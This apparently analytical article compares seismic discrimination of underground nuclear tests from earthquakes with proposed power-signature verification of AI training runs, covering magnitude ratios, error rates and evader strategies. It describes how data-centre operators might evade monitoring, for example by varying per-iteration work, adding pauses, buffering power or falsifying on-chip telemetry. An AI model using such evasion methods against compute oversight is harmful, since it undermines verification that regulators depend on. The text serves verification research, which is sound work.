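# How Hard Physical Signatures Are to Change: Nuclear Explosions and AI Training Compared

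## What it means for a signature to be hard to change

A physical signature is a pattern that an activity leaves in something an outsider can measure, such as ground motion, electric power, heat or the traffic on a cable. Since the late 1950s, seismologists have studied the signatures of underground nuclear explosions so that governments can check limits on testing. Researchers in AI governance now propose to check limits on the training of AI models in a similar way. Both schemes need a verifier, who takes the measurements and decides whether someone has broken a rule. Both must also work against an evader, who may reshape the signature, meaning change it while still carrying out the activity.

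The verifier of a test ban has to find a few explosions among many earthquakes. The International Data Centre in Vienna analyses recordings for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, and its reviewed bulletin lists 815,005 events from 2000 to 2024 (Ali and Alamneh, 2025). Only North Korea announced nuclear tests in those years, six in total. The centre uses software to screen out events that are clearly not nuclear explosions. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham (2025), in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, expect it to remove about 32% of events in an ordinary year. Another 35% are too small for the software to consider, and 19% come with too little data. The remaining 14%, some 5,000 events a year, have no feature that would rule out an explosion, though almost all of them are earthquakes.

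The verifier of an AI agreement has fewer places to watch, but the boundary between AI training and other computing is less obvious. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and adds that a site's power load does not show whether it does AI work at all. Inside an AI site, the operator (the party that runs the chips) can use the same hardware to train a model, serve a finished one to customers, or do graphics and scientific computing.

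Proposed rules single out training. Typically, a run above a set number of arithmetic operations must be registered, reported or audited, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was an early proposal to verify such rules by monitoring compute. But counting chips and hours gives only an upper limit on the compute used for training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that one cluster over one period could run a single large training run, several small ones, or no training at all. To apply the rule, the verifier has to recognise which of these took place.

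### Seismic waves and two scales of size

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send out several types of waves. P waves compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S waves shake the rock at right angles to their direction of travel, move more slowly than P waves and cannot pass through liquids. Seismologists call both types body waves because they cross the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the outside of the Earth, arrive last and often have the largest amplitude. At a period of 20 seconds and a speed of about 3 kilometres per second, their wavelength is about 60 kilometres.

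Seismologists use two magnitude scales to put a size on an event. Body-wave magnitude comes from P waves with a frequency near 1 Hz:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + B(d, h)

Here A is the largest vertical movement of the ground in the first few seconds of the P wave, T is the wave's period, and B corrects for the distance d and the depth h of the event. Surface-wave magnitude comes from waves near 0.05 Hz, which is a period of about 20 seconds:

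Ms = log₁₀(A/T) + b log₁₀ d + C

The constants b and C are empirical. Because the scales are logarithmic, an increase of one unit in magnitude means ten times the amplitude at a given period.

A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock that takes up its energy well registers at about mb 4.0. The yield that produces a given magnitude can vary about tenfold, depending on the rock and how the region transmits seismic waves. *Identifying Seismic Events* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1988) estimates that about 7,500 earthquakes a year worldwide reach mb 4.0 or above and 59,000 reach mb 3.0 or above, so a verifier looking for small tests has many more earthquakes to sort through. Verifiers can tell explosions from earthquakes because the two divide their energy differently among the different types of seismic waves.

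### What the chips do in training and in inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, that turn a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a prediction of the next token. Training changes the weights. Inference uses fixed weights to produce output. A large training run repeats one cycle, the iteration, many thousands of times:

1. **Forward pass.** Each group of chips runs its share of a batch of text through the model and compares the predictions with the real text. The average error is the loss.
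2. **Backward pass.** The chips work back through the model to compute the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass.
3. **Gradient exchange.** Each group has so far seen only its own share of the batch. The groups average their gradients over the network, so that every copy of the model will make the same change.
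4. **Optimizer update.** The chips alter the weights. In the simplest version each weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is its averaged gradient and η is a small step size.

Large models are usually trained synchronously, which means every chip waits for the slowest before the next iteration begins. Power therefore tends to rise while the chips compute and fall while they communicate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle repeats about once a second.

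Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once in a short burst of heavy arithmetic. In the second, decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Like training, decode proceeds in steps, but a server handles many requests together and adds or drops some at every step, so the work keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues model decode's power draw as a broad band of fluctuation with no regular cycle. Both phases consist only of forward passes, with no backward pass, gradient exchange or optimizer update.

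### Missed detections and false alarms

A discriminant is a measured quantity whose value differs between two kinds of source. A single threshold rarely classifies every case correctly.

Suppose a verifier computes a score from each hour of a power meter's readings. The score averages 10 during inference and 16 during training, and in both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The verifier raises an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold. An hour of inference above the threshold is a false alarm, and an hour of training below it is a missed detection. The last column of the table shows what happens if the operator reshapes the training run so that its average score falls from 16 to 14.

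| Threshold | False alarms | Missed detections | Missed after reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 31% |
| 14.65 | 1% | 25% | 63% |

Raising the threshold reduces falsealarms but misses more training. At the higher threshold, the operator could hide most hours of training by closing only a third of the gap between the signatures of training and inference.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the activity is. If the site runs 1,000 hours of inference and 10 of training, the lower threshold produces about 67 false alarms and 9 true ones, so most alarms are wrong even though the test is right 93% of the time. Longer observation gives the verifier more chances to catch a training run, but also more chances of a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a main training run would trip it. At that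 rate, testing every window would produce nearly three false alarms a day at an innocent site, so for day-long observation they hold the false-alarm rate to 0.1% for the whole run.

Classifiers trained on a public set of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. None of those jobs were deliberately disguised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful that inspectors could handle ordinary variation, arguing that much inference will run on a few popular models whose signatures they could learn. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists robustness to deliberate disguise as unsolved.

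Test-ban monitors lean the other way and accept a long list of unexplained events rather than discard an explosion. The International Data Centre computes a score from the ratio of P to S waves but does not use it for screening, because its use would raise the chance of screening out a real explosion. (The centre's staff call that error a "false positive", since their software tests for events that are not nuclear. In the terms used here it is a missed detection.)

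An error rate also differs from an opportunity to cheat. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a network of stations wholly outside the Soviet Union would fail to identify, by routine seismic means, about 18 of the roughly 180 earthquakes a year at or above mb 4.0 on Soviet land. It did not count these as 18 opportunities to cheat, because someone planning a test would face only a one-in-ten chance that the event went unidentified. This reasoning holds if the errors are random, but fails if the evader can learn what makes an event ambiguous and cause it on purpose. The difficulty of changing a signature therefore matters as much as the overlap between two populations that nobody has tampered with.

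### Source, path and report

An evader can intervene at three places between the activity and the verifier's decision.

The source is the activity and its immediate setting. For a nuclear test, that means the device, its yield and the hole or cavity around it. In a data centre, it means the computation and the schedule on which the chips run it, so an operator who inserts pauses between iterations changes the source.

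The path is whatever lies between the source and the sensor. Seismic waves may cross thousands of kilometres of rock, which no evader can alter, although a state can choose a test site whose rock transmits waves poorly. In a data centre, a facility meter measures power outside the chips, at the level of a rack, a row or the whole site. The path from a chip to this meter is much shorter than a seismic path and consists of power supplies, wiring and perhaps batteries, all on the operator's premises. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls everything behind the meter. They acknowledge that a large enough energy store would flatten the load and erase any signature in it, but they do not model that case.

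The report is the data the verifier receives from the sensor. An evader who falsifies it does not need to change the source or the path. Seismologists guard against this with tamper protection and with stations outside the monitored country. For AI chips, the risk depends on where the reading originates. On-chip telemetry, a chip's own readings of its power, temperature and utilisation, comes from silicon the operator controls. A meter that the verifier owns and seals does not have this weakness.

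A reading can fall on either side of this line, depending on who the evader is. Heim and colleagues consider a customer who rents chips from an honest cloud company. The customer can fake a name or an address, but can hardly alter the company's record of how many chips were rented and for how long. To change the power or utilisation readings, the customer has to change the computation, which would probably reduce performance. If the cloud company itself is the evader, it controls all of these records.

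### Three degrees of fixity

A signature is fixed if nobody can change it while the activity continues. Depth comes close to this in seismology, because some earthquakes are deeper than any explosion an evader could set off. The deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 were at about 2.5 kilometres, and hardly anyone has drilled below 10 kilometres, so seismologists can class an event as an earthquake once they are confident that it was deeper than 15 kilometres.

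A signature is costly if the evader can change it but must give something up to do so. In training, this can be a throughput cost, which is the training speed lost to reshaping the signature, as when chips sit idle to break up a rhythm. It can also be a learning cost, which is the extra data or compute needed to reach the same loss because the model learns less efficiently on the altered schedule. A run can keep its full speed and still have a large learning cost, so a study that measures only one of the two may understate the total.

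A signature is easy to change if the operator gives up almost nothing by changing it. Whether it is easy to change depends partly on the verifier's method. Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator can defeat a search for a fixed frequency in the power draw by varying the work in each iteration, without losing throughput. A detector that follows the frequency as it drifts is much harder to evade.

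How hard a signature is to change also depends on how the activity is described. In synchronous training, every chip pauses to wait for the others, but an operator who found a good way to train without that pause would still be training. Kimpson and colleagues leave that operator out of their threat model. The optimizer update is more clearly a fixed part of training, since a run that never changes the weights is not training. But a given sensor may not detect even an indispensable step. For instance, chips exchange gradients over a cluster's internal network, so the exchange can't be detected by monitoring outside traffic.

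## How explosions and earthquakes radiate differently

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction for a fraction of a second. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, usually over a wider area and for longer. Seismologists look for this difference with two discriminants. The mb:Ms discriminant compares body-wave magnitude with surface-wave magnitude, and the P/S ratio compares the amplitudes of compressional and shear waves in the same frequency band. Seismologists also estimate the depth of the source, which can rule out an explosion if the source is deeper than anyone can drill.

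The two ratios are less reliable than depth. Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, describe both as empirical, meaning that seismologists found them in recordings of past tests and have only partly explained them. An evader cannot avoid a feature that every explosion must have, but these ratios may be patterns that past tests happened to share, in which case a future test may not show them.

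### Source depth

Depth is hard to measure, and arrival times alone give a poor estimate. The P waves that reach distant stations leave the source steeply downwards, so waves from a source 10 kilometres deeper have a shorter path and reach all of these stations about a second and a half sooner. A shallower event that happened a second and a half earlier would produce nearly the same arrival times. Even with data from closer stations, according to Bowers and Selby, depth estimates are typically unreliable for sources less than 50 kilometres down.

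Reflections from the Earth's surface offer a way round this. Some P waves leave the source upwards, bounce off the surface and follow the direct wave to the station. Seismologists call this reflection pP. A similar one, sP, leaves the source as an S wave and turns into a P wave at the surface. Because pP has to go up and come back down, it arrives after the direct wave by about

delay ≈ 2h cos θ / v

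where h is the depth of the source, v is the speed of P waves in the rock above it and θ is the angle between the upward path and the vertical. The time of the event drops out. With a speed of 6 kilometres per second and a nearly vertical path, a source at 30 kilometres gives a delay of 10 seconds, and a source at 6 kilometres a delay of 2 seconds. At 1 kilometre the delay is only a third of a second. That is shorter than one cycle of a 1 Hz wave, so the reflection merges with the direct P wave.

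Analysts have found these reflections harder to pick out routinely than they expected. When candidate reflections appear at three or more distant stations, analysts can check them by comparing their amplitudes with those expected from fault slip at the implied depth. The International Data Centre's provisional rule, as Bowers and Selby described it in 2009, screened out an event only if its source was deeper than 10 kilometres with 97.5% confidence, after a further allowance (20 kilometres, for example) for errors in the model of the Earth. About 15% of the events in the reviewed bulletin met this criterion. Many earthquakes start in the top 10 or 20 kilometres of the crust, and a rule like this leaves them unresolved.

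An mb 4.3 earthquake on 13 March 2003 near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, shows how much work one such case can take. Its P waves were unusually simple and pushed the ground upwards first at every distant station, as an explosion's would. Selby and other seismologists collected surface-wave recordings from 16 stations, most of them outside the treaty's network, and matched them to slip on a fault about 6 kilometres down. No one has fired a nuclear device that deep, but the earthquake was still too shallow for the automatic rule.

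A short-period surface wave called Rg also points to a shallow source, in roughly the top 3 kilometres. A station in China recorded a clear Rg from North Korea's 2006 nuclear test but none from a nearby earthquake at mid-crustal depth. But stations more than 150 kilometres away rarely detect Rg at the higher end of its frequency range, and a shallow source can also be a mine collapse or an earthquake.

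### Outward push and slip on a fault

An explosion compresses the rock on all sides, so the first P wave should push the ground up at every station. Slip on a fault compresses the rock in two opposite quadrants and stretches it in the other two, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. This test fails when one block rides up over the other on a fault that slopes at about 45 degrees, as in the Lop Nor earthquake. One of the compressed quadrants then points straight down, roughly the direction in which P waves leave for distant stations.

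The type of source also affects the surface waves. Rayleigh waves move the ground up and down and back and forth along the direction of travel, and Love waves move it from side to side. A perfectly symmetrical push would produce Rayleigh waves but no Love waves, while slip on a fault generally produces both. Seismologists measure Ms from Rayleigh waves, and in the 1960s they noticed that explosions usually have a smaller Ms than earthquakes with the same mb.

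In *Physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods*, Stevens and Day (1985) used computer models to find out why. They compared six three-dimensional simulations of earthquakes with eight models of explosions in different rocks and identified four causes.

The largest difference was in the source spectrum, which is how strongly the source radiates at each frequency. A source radiates about evenly up to its corner frequency, and the amplitude falls above that. Sources that finish sooner have higher corner frequencies. A large earthquake takes seconds to break its fault, so its corner frequency is below the 1 Hz at which seismologists measure mb, and its P waves at 1 Hz are weak compared with its 20-second surface waves. An explosion finishes sooner, so its amplitude at 1 Hz is reduced less. Stevens and Day found that this difference contributes about 0.5 magnitude unit to the separation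 between large explosions and earthquakes, which is a factor of three in amplitude. Small earthquakes also finish quickly, so their corner frequencies are above 1 Hz, and the difference disappears below mb 4.5.

An explosion pushes outward, while an earthquake slips along a fault. This difference in mechanism contributed about 0.35 unit on average, but the effect varies with the fault's orientation, which scattered the earthquakes by half a unit in either direction. An unfavourable orientation can therefore more than cancel the 0.35 unit.

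The rock around the source also affects the ratio of surface-wave to body-wave amplitude, which grows roughly as √(ρα³), where ρ is the rock's density and α the speed of P waves in it. Earthquakes tend to start in deeper and stiffer rock than explosions. If an earthquake occurs in rock with a density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre and a P-wave speed of 6 kilometres per second, and an explosion occurs in porous volcanic rock with values of 2.0 and 3, the earthquake's ratio is 3.3 times as high by this formula, a difference of 0.5 magnitude unit. If the explosion is in granite, with values of 2.6 and 5, the difference shrinks to about 0.1 unit. This part of the separation therefore depends on where the tester digs.

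The remaining cause is interference from pP, the P wave reflected from the surface above the source. For an explosion, this reflection reaches the station upside down. If the surface reflected perfectly, the amplitude of the combined P wave at frequency f would be 2|sin(πfτ)| times that of the direct wave, where τ is the delay of the reflection. At 1 Hz, a delay of half a second doubles the amplitude and raises mb by 0.3. A delay of a tenth of a second, from a much shallower shot, cuts the amplitude to 62% and lowers mb by 0.2. Since a lower mb makes the surface waves look relatively strong, interference helps the verifier identify large, deeply buried explosions but can make small, shallow ones look more like earthquakes.

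For large events, spectrum and mechanism together separate the two populations by about 0.85 unit, a sevenfold difference in relative amplitude. Below mb 4.5, only the 0.35 unit from the mechanism remains. That separation has scatter, and the rock and depth of burial can widen or narrow it. A one-kiloton test in hard rock, at about mb 4.0, falls in this range. Stevens and Day therefore predicted that the populations would overlap at small magnitudes.

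Some seismologists have seen explosions and earthquakes converge at low magnitude, while others found that they moved further apart at the Nevada Test Site, where the United States carried out most of its underground tests. Surface waves from small explosions can also be too weak to measure. Taylor (1995), in *A Review of Broadband Regional Discrimination Studies of NTS Explosions*, reports that Nevada explosions below about mb 3.5 to 4 often had no measurable surface waves, although earthquakes produced measurable ones down to about mb 2.5. An earlier report by Stevens and Day, *The physical basis of mb:Ms and variable frequency magnitude methods*, examined an alternative that compares a source's strength at different frequencies. In theory, it separated mb 4.0 explosions in granite from earthquakes very clearly at 2 Hz and above, but it did less well for explosions in softer rock, especially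 small ones.

### A screening line and the North Korean tests

The International Data Centre turned the mb:Ms pattern into a rule for screening. Its first, provisional line was

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

An event well above the line has too much surface-wave energy for an explosion of its mb, so the centre can screen it out. An event below the line stays on the list.

At an mb of 4.3, the line separating earthquakes from explosions lies at Ms 3.18. The Lop Nor earthquake had that mb and an Ms of 3.63, which puts it 0.45 above the line, on the earthquake side. An average explosion has an Ms about 1.4 below its mb, so at mb 4.3 its Ms would be about 2.9, which is 0.28 below the line, on the explosion side.

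North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had an mb of 3.94 and an Ms of 2.83, which put it 0.1 above the line, on the earthquake side. For the second test, in May 2009, Koch reports that the centre's bulletin gave an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. That test was also above the line, by nearly 0.2.

The tests led the centre to reconsider its rule, as Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation*, recount. The old line had assumed that the gap between mb and Ms widens as explosions get smaller: it put the boundary 0.95 below mb for an event of mb 5, and 1.2 below for one of mb 4. Selby and two colleagues recommended a line with a slope of one, which applies the same difference, Ms − mb, at every size. Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, built a statistical test on it:

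Z = [(Ms − mb) + 1.4] / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

The numerator is the amount by which an event exceeds the explosion average of −1.4, and n is the number of stations that measured Ms. The 0.1 is the variance of noise at a single station, and its effect shrinks as more stations contribute. The 0.15 is the variance from errors in the model, such as a wrong assumption about the local rock. All stations share these errors, so averaging cannot remove them. Z determines a p-value, the probability that an explosion would show at least this much surface-wave energy. The verifier screens an event out only if p is very small.

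| Event | mb | Ms | Ms on the old line | p in the slope-one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average explosion | 4.3 | 2.90 | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| Lop Nor earthquake, 2003 | 4.3 | 3.63 | 3.18 | 0.03 |
| Indian test, 1998 | 5.0 | 3.30 | 4.05 | 0.8 |
| North Korean test, 2006 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 0.2 |
| North Korean test, 2009 | 4.62 | 3.69 | 3.58 | 0.12 |

The 2009 row uses Anderson and Selby's magnitudes, from 27 stations. The Lop Nor value assumes the 12 stations that measured its Ms, and the values for India and for North Korea in 2006 assume 10 stations.

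The slope-one test keeps both North Korean nuclear explosions on the list. Without the 0.15 for model error, however, the 2009 explosion would lie more than seven standard errors above the explosion average even with a slope of one, and the software would wrongly screen it out.

This protection makes earthquakes harder to clear. If the centre accepted only a 1% risk of discarding an explosion, an event of mb 4.3 measured at 12 stations would need an Ms of about 3.8 to drop off the list, and the Lop Nor earthquake would stay on it. In *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025) report that mb:Ms screens out about 40% of events. Small events are the hardest to clear by any criterion. Villagrán and colleagues found that the centre's screening as a whole removes 95% of the largest events but about 45% of those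 between mb 3.5 and 4. Another 38% of those smaller events have too little data.

In *Effects of Secondary Sources of Underground Nuclear Explosions on the mb:Ms Criterion*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why the North Korean tests had such strong surface waves. Besides pushing outwards, a large explosion damages the surrounding rock, which can stretch along one axis and contract along the other two without changing its volume. In their simulated seismograms, Ms fell as this secondary source grew stronger. They argue that the first five North Korean tests did too little damage to lower Ms much, so mb:Ms failed to identify them as explosions. The sixth, in 2017, was much larger and caused extensive damage, and mb:Ms identified it as an explosion. The change from failure to success came at about mb 5.

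If Xu and colleagues are right, the low Ms of many historical tests came partly from broken rock, and an explosion that breaks less rock looks more like an earthquake. Their account is not settled. They acknowledge that differences in the source spectrum may also explain why the method worked for the sixth test, which would fit Stevens and Day's results for large events. Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, examined yield, depth and the loss of P-wave energy along the path as other possible influences, and thought the physical basis of the criterion was still not fully understood.

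### Surface waves that a simple explosion would not make

Even tests that fall on the correct side of the line can produce surface waves that theory does not predict. India announced that it had set off three nuclear devices at once on 11 May 1998. The event had an mb of 5.0 and an Ms of 3.3, which put it far on the explosion side. But its Rayleigh waves were inverted at every station that recorded them, so the ground rose where a simple explosion would have made it fall.

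Similar reversals turn up in older records. A study of 71 explosions at the Soviet test site at Shagan River, in Kazakhstan, found four with reversed Rayleigh waves in all directions and three more in which reversals dominated. The usual explanation is tectonic release, in which the explosion weakens rock that was already under stress, and the rock slips like a small earthquake, sending out surface waves of its own.

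If the slip can send out stronger surface waves than the explosion itself, it is unclear why explosions should have a low Ms at all. An argument from 1972 relied on averaging. When blocks slide horizontally past each other, their surface waves add to the explosion's in some directions and subtract from them in others, so stations all round the source should get the right average. But the argument assumes this type of slip, which seismologists inferred for Nevada. Bowers and Selby point out that it does not seem to apply to Shagan River or to the Indian test. The anomalous explosions that seismologists have studied still separate from earthquakes on mb:Ms, but the reason is not known.

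Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998 was less clear. Stations in Saudi Arabia and Thailand recorded Love waves larger than the Rayleigh waves, although a simple explosion would make no Love waves. A careful measurement gave an Ms of 3.44 against an mb of 4.9, which placed the test between the explosions and earthquakes previously recorded in Eurasia. It could have been mistaken for a deep earthquake, which also produces weak surface waves. Simple P waves at stations in Australia, Antarctica and the United States ruled out an earthquake 5 kilometres down or deeper, and so low an Ms is suspicious for a shallow source.

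Analysts can also fit whole waveforms instead of comparing two magnitudes. Ogden and colleagues modelled the six North Korean tests, a later collapse at the site and five earthquakes as mixtures of volume change, slip and the kind of stretching that Xu and colleagues simulated. Each nuclear test came out as at least half expansion, the earthquakes as mostly slip and the collapse as mostly contraction, and the three groups formed separate clusters. The method therefore correctly classified tests that mb:Ms had placed among the earthquakes. But when they analysed the collapse in a slightly higher frequency band, it came out as an explosion, with a worse but still reasonable fit. For shallow sources, vertical ground motion also looks the same whether it comes from an explosion or from vertical stretching without any change of volume.

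### Why explosions make few S waves

A perfectly symmetrical push in uniform rock makes no S waves. Every particle moves directly away from the centre or towards it, so the displacement has the form u = f(r, t) r̂, where r is the distance from the centre and r̂ is the outward direction. Its curl, which measures how much the motion twists or shears the rock, is zero, and S waves carry only motion with a non-zero curl. Slip on a fault, by contrast, shears the rock. At a distance, its strongest S waves are about five times as large as its strongest P waves. This factor is the cube of the ratio of P-wave speed to S-wave speed, which is about 1.7 in ordinary rock.

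Real explosions do make S waves, and Bowers and Selby list several possible origins. P waves can turn partly into S waves at the Earth's surface, especially where the ground is uneven. Rg waves can scatter into S waves near the source. S waves may also come from spall, in which the layers above the explosion lift off and fall back, and from cracks in the rock around the device, which do not open evenly in all directions.

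How weak these S waves are depends on their frequency. The P/S ratios of explosions and earthquakes overlap below about 2 Hz and separate above it. To explain this, the seismologist Fisk conjectured in 2006 that an explosion's S waves in hard rock have the same spectrum as its P waves, except that their corner frequency is lower by the ratio of the S-wave speed to the P-wave speed. If the P waves have a corner at 5 Hz, the S waves have theirs near 3 Hz, so between 3 and 5 Hz the S waves weaken while the P waves stay level. If both amplitudes fall with the square of the frequency beyond their corners, the P/S ratio ends up about three times as high as it was at low frequencies.

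According to Fisk, the ratio becomes reliable only around and above the corner frequency of the P waves. Smaller explosions have higher corner frequencies, so the verifier would have to measure at higher frequencies to recognise them.

*Explosion Generated Seismic Waves and P/S Methods of Discrimination from Earthquakes* (2017) describes six shots from the Source Physics Experiments, a series of chemical explosions in Nevada. The shots were fired in the same granite borehole, with yields between 0.1 and 5 tons of TNT. After correction for the rock's properties, their P/S ratios were very similar whatever the yield, and the largest shots had ratios comparable to those of far larger nuclear tests. These results suggest that most of an explosion's S waves start out as P waves and surface waves and convert along the way. They also count against models in which the ratio depends on source size.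 Bowers and Selby had concluded nearly the opposite from earlier studies, reasoning that S waves converted from P waves should have kept the P waves' corner frequency.

If conversion is the main cause, the ratio should work for very small explosions at any station that can detect their S waves. If Fisk is right, it will fail for small explosions at any station too far away to receive the high frequencies.

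Rock absorbs high frequencies fastest, so a station thousands of kilometres from a small event receives little above 2 Hz. Enough high-frequency signal survives to measure the P/S ratio at regional distances of about 200 to 1,500 kilometres, where *Exploring the Effects of Emplacement Conditions on Explosion P/S Ratios* (2022) calls the ratio well established. Much of the shear energy arrives at these distances as Lg, S waves trapped in the crust. Scattering along the way also reduces the differences between directions, so the ratio depends less on where the station lies relative to the fault.

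*Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (2018) compares seismograms from a South Korean station that recorded North Korea's sixth test from 475 kilometres away and a South Korean earthquake from 285 kilometres. Between 4 and 8 Hz, Lg is strong for the earthquake and relatively weak for the explosion. Two studies of P/S ratios also clearly distinguished North Korea's 2006 test from earthquakes, although its mb:Ms value was at the edge of the earthquake range.

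### Error rates for P/S

The path between source and station can change the ratio between P-wave and S-wave amplitudes as much as the source does. Across one array of instruments in Norway, the P waves from an explosion and an earthquake varied in amplitude by a factor of up to eight, while the S waves hardly varied. Across a network in Kyrgyzstan, P waves varied by a factor of 20. Verifiers therefore average over many stations and correct for each region.

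The corrections for region are substantial. In *Discrimination of Earthquakes and Explosions in Southern Russia*, Kim, Aharonian and colleagues measured the ratio of P to Lg waves between 10 and 20 Hz in recordings from 1992. The ratio averaged about 3 for explosions, presumably quarry blasts, and 1 for earthquakes. In the eastern United States the averages were 1.25 and 0.5, so a typical blast there had a ratio closer to that of a southern Russian earthquake than a southern Russian explosion. Using a threshold fitted to southern Russia, Kim and colleagues misclassified 3 of 42 events, about 7%, compared with about 1% in the eastern United States. They set these thresholds using the same kind of data they then classified, which tends to understate the error rates.

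Taylor reviewed a study of 233 nuclear explosions in Nevada and 130 earthquakes in the western United States, recorded at four stations. The study tested twelve discriminants, including mb:Ms and the ratio of Lg to P waves. Used alone, they misclassified between a few per cent and 40% of events at a single station, and up to 25% when averaged over the network. These figures cover only the 50 to 75% of events for which analysts could take the measurement. The Lg ratio performed inconsistently in its original form, but later work improved it significantly by using frequencies of 6 to 8 Hz. Combining several discriminants also reduced the errors. Most of the remaining errors involved events with poor recordings at only a few stations, but a few well-recorded events were also misclassified.

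To identify very small explosions, verifiers need stations within 200 kilometres, where the P/S ratio has been tested for less time and with more mixed results. *Analysis of Seismic P/S Ratios From Chemical Explosions* notes that the ratio separates explosions from earthquakes at some stations in this range but not at many others.

The test near Mount St Helens, a volcano in the north-western United States, shows how well a dense network can distinguish explosions from earthquakes. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* covers 23 borehole explosions with local magnitudes between 0.9 and 2.3, and 406 earthquakes between 1 and 3.3. Up to 95 seismographs recorded them, mostly from less than 120 kilometres away. The median ratio from at least 16 stations correctly classified at least 98% of the explosions and misclassified at most 6.3% of the earthquakes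 as explosions. Frequencies of about 10 to 18 Hz worked best. Results were worse with smaller arrays, especially those of four stations or fewer.

These rates are good for such small events, but 6.3% of 406 earthquakes is about 26 false alarms, more than the 23 explosions in the test. With so few explosions, even identifying all of them correctly would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%.

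Magnitude and depth only weakly affected the ratio at Mount St Helens, which fits the Nevada experiments better than Fisk's account. But the best frequency band was well above the 2 Hz or so that suffices for larger explosions, as Fisk would expect. This comparison is imperfect because short paths preserve high frequencies whatever their origin.

*Investigating Seismic Source Discrimination at Local and Near-Regional Distances* (Merrett, Green and colleagues, 2025) examined 217 events in Britain from 2014 to 2016, including earthquakes, quarry blasts, offshore explosions and tremors caused by mining. The researchers averaged the P/S ratio over at least six stations without correcting for the path the waves travelled. Explosions separated well from the other events above 8 Hz and completely between 20 and 22 Hz. Because the study compared many frequency bands on one set of events, the complete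 separation in one band needs to be confirmed on other data. A neural network that other researchers had trained on French recordings was 95.8% accurate in Britain, only slightly below its 98.5% in France. It appeared to have learned on its own to use something like the P/S ratio.

Some errors come from data processing rather than physics. After Pakistan's 1998 test, an automated analysis paired P waves from a nearby earthquake with S waves from the explosion and reported a ratio typical of an earthquake. The data centre still computes the P/S ratio but does not use it to screen events. In *Developing a Predictive Capability for P-to-S Discriminants*, Alfaro-Diaz (2023) proposes making the ratio's reliability explicit by fitting probability distributions to Nevada recordings. A verifier could then set an acceptable rate for one type of error and predict how well the ratio will distinguish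 explosions from earthquakes at each magnitude.

### The explosions on record

All these error rates come from past nuclear tests, which Bowers and Selby stress are not a random sample of possible ones. Most took place at a few sites, at depths chosen to contain radioactivity, with little thought for whether anyone would detect the seismic waves. Someone hiding a test would choose differently, and might fire it in a large cavity, for instance.

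In Nevada, a seismic signature that looked like a property of explosions depended on how testers normally buried their bombs. One of the discriminants in Taylor's review compares the strength of Lg at 1 to 2 Hz with its strength at 6 to 8 Hz. Below a magnitude of about 5, earthquakes in the region had relatively more high-frequency energy than explosions, and the discriminant was among the best available for small events. But it consistently misclassified a few explosions that were buried deeper than containment required. Later work suggested that explosions' usual excess of low frequencies came partly from spall, which shallower shots produce more readily, and partly from weak, porous rock near the device.

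The P/S ratio has passed a better test of this kind, because it identified explosions in North Korea, where nobody had tested nuclear weapons before. Explosions should also have higher ratios than earthquakes because a symmetrical outward push produces weaker shear waves than slip on a fault. Seismologists cannot yet calculate from theory how much weaker these waves will be in a given rock at a given depth, so they use recorded explosions to set the threshold. At small magnitudes, nearly all of those explosions are chemical. Many are quarry blasts, which set off a row of charges one after another. Merrett and colleagues suspect that this is why British explosions on land had lower P/S ratios than those at sea in some frequency bands.

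Seismologists do not yet know what limits how well these methods work in new places. *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) applied them to the Kiruna mine in northern Sweden, where the blasts are 800 to 900 metres down, whereas the American explosions used for comparison were near the surface. The geology and the way the explosives were fired both differed, so the study does not show which of them limits a discriminant more in a new region.

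## What a hidden nuclear test can and cannot change

A state that wants to hide a nuclear test could try to shrink the test's seismic signal, mask it with waves from another source, or make the explosion look like an earthquake. The first two methods are meant to prevent detection, where a verifier notices that an event took place, and the third is meant to prevent correct identification, where the verifier decides what the event was.

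In 1988, the US Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the known schemes for hiding a nuclear test. It called a scheme credible only if the scheme was technically feasible and gave the cheating country a worthwhile advantage. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reviewed most of the same schemes with another 24 years of data.

### Firing the device in a cavity

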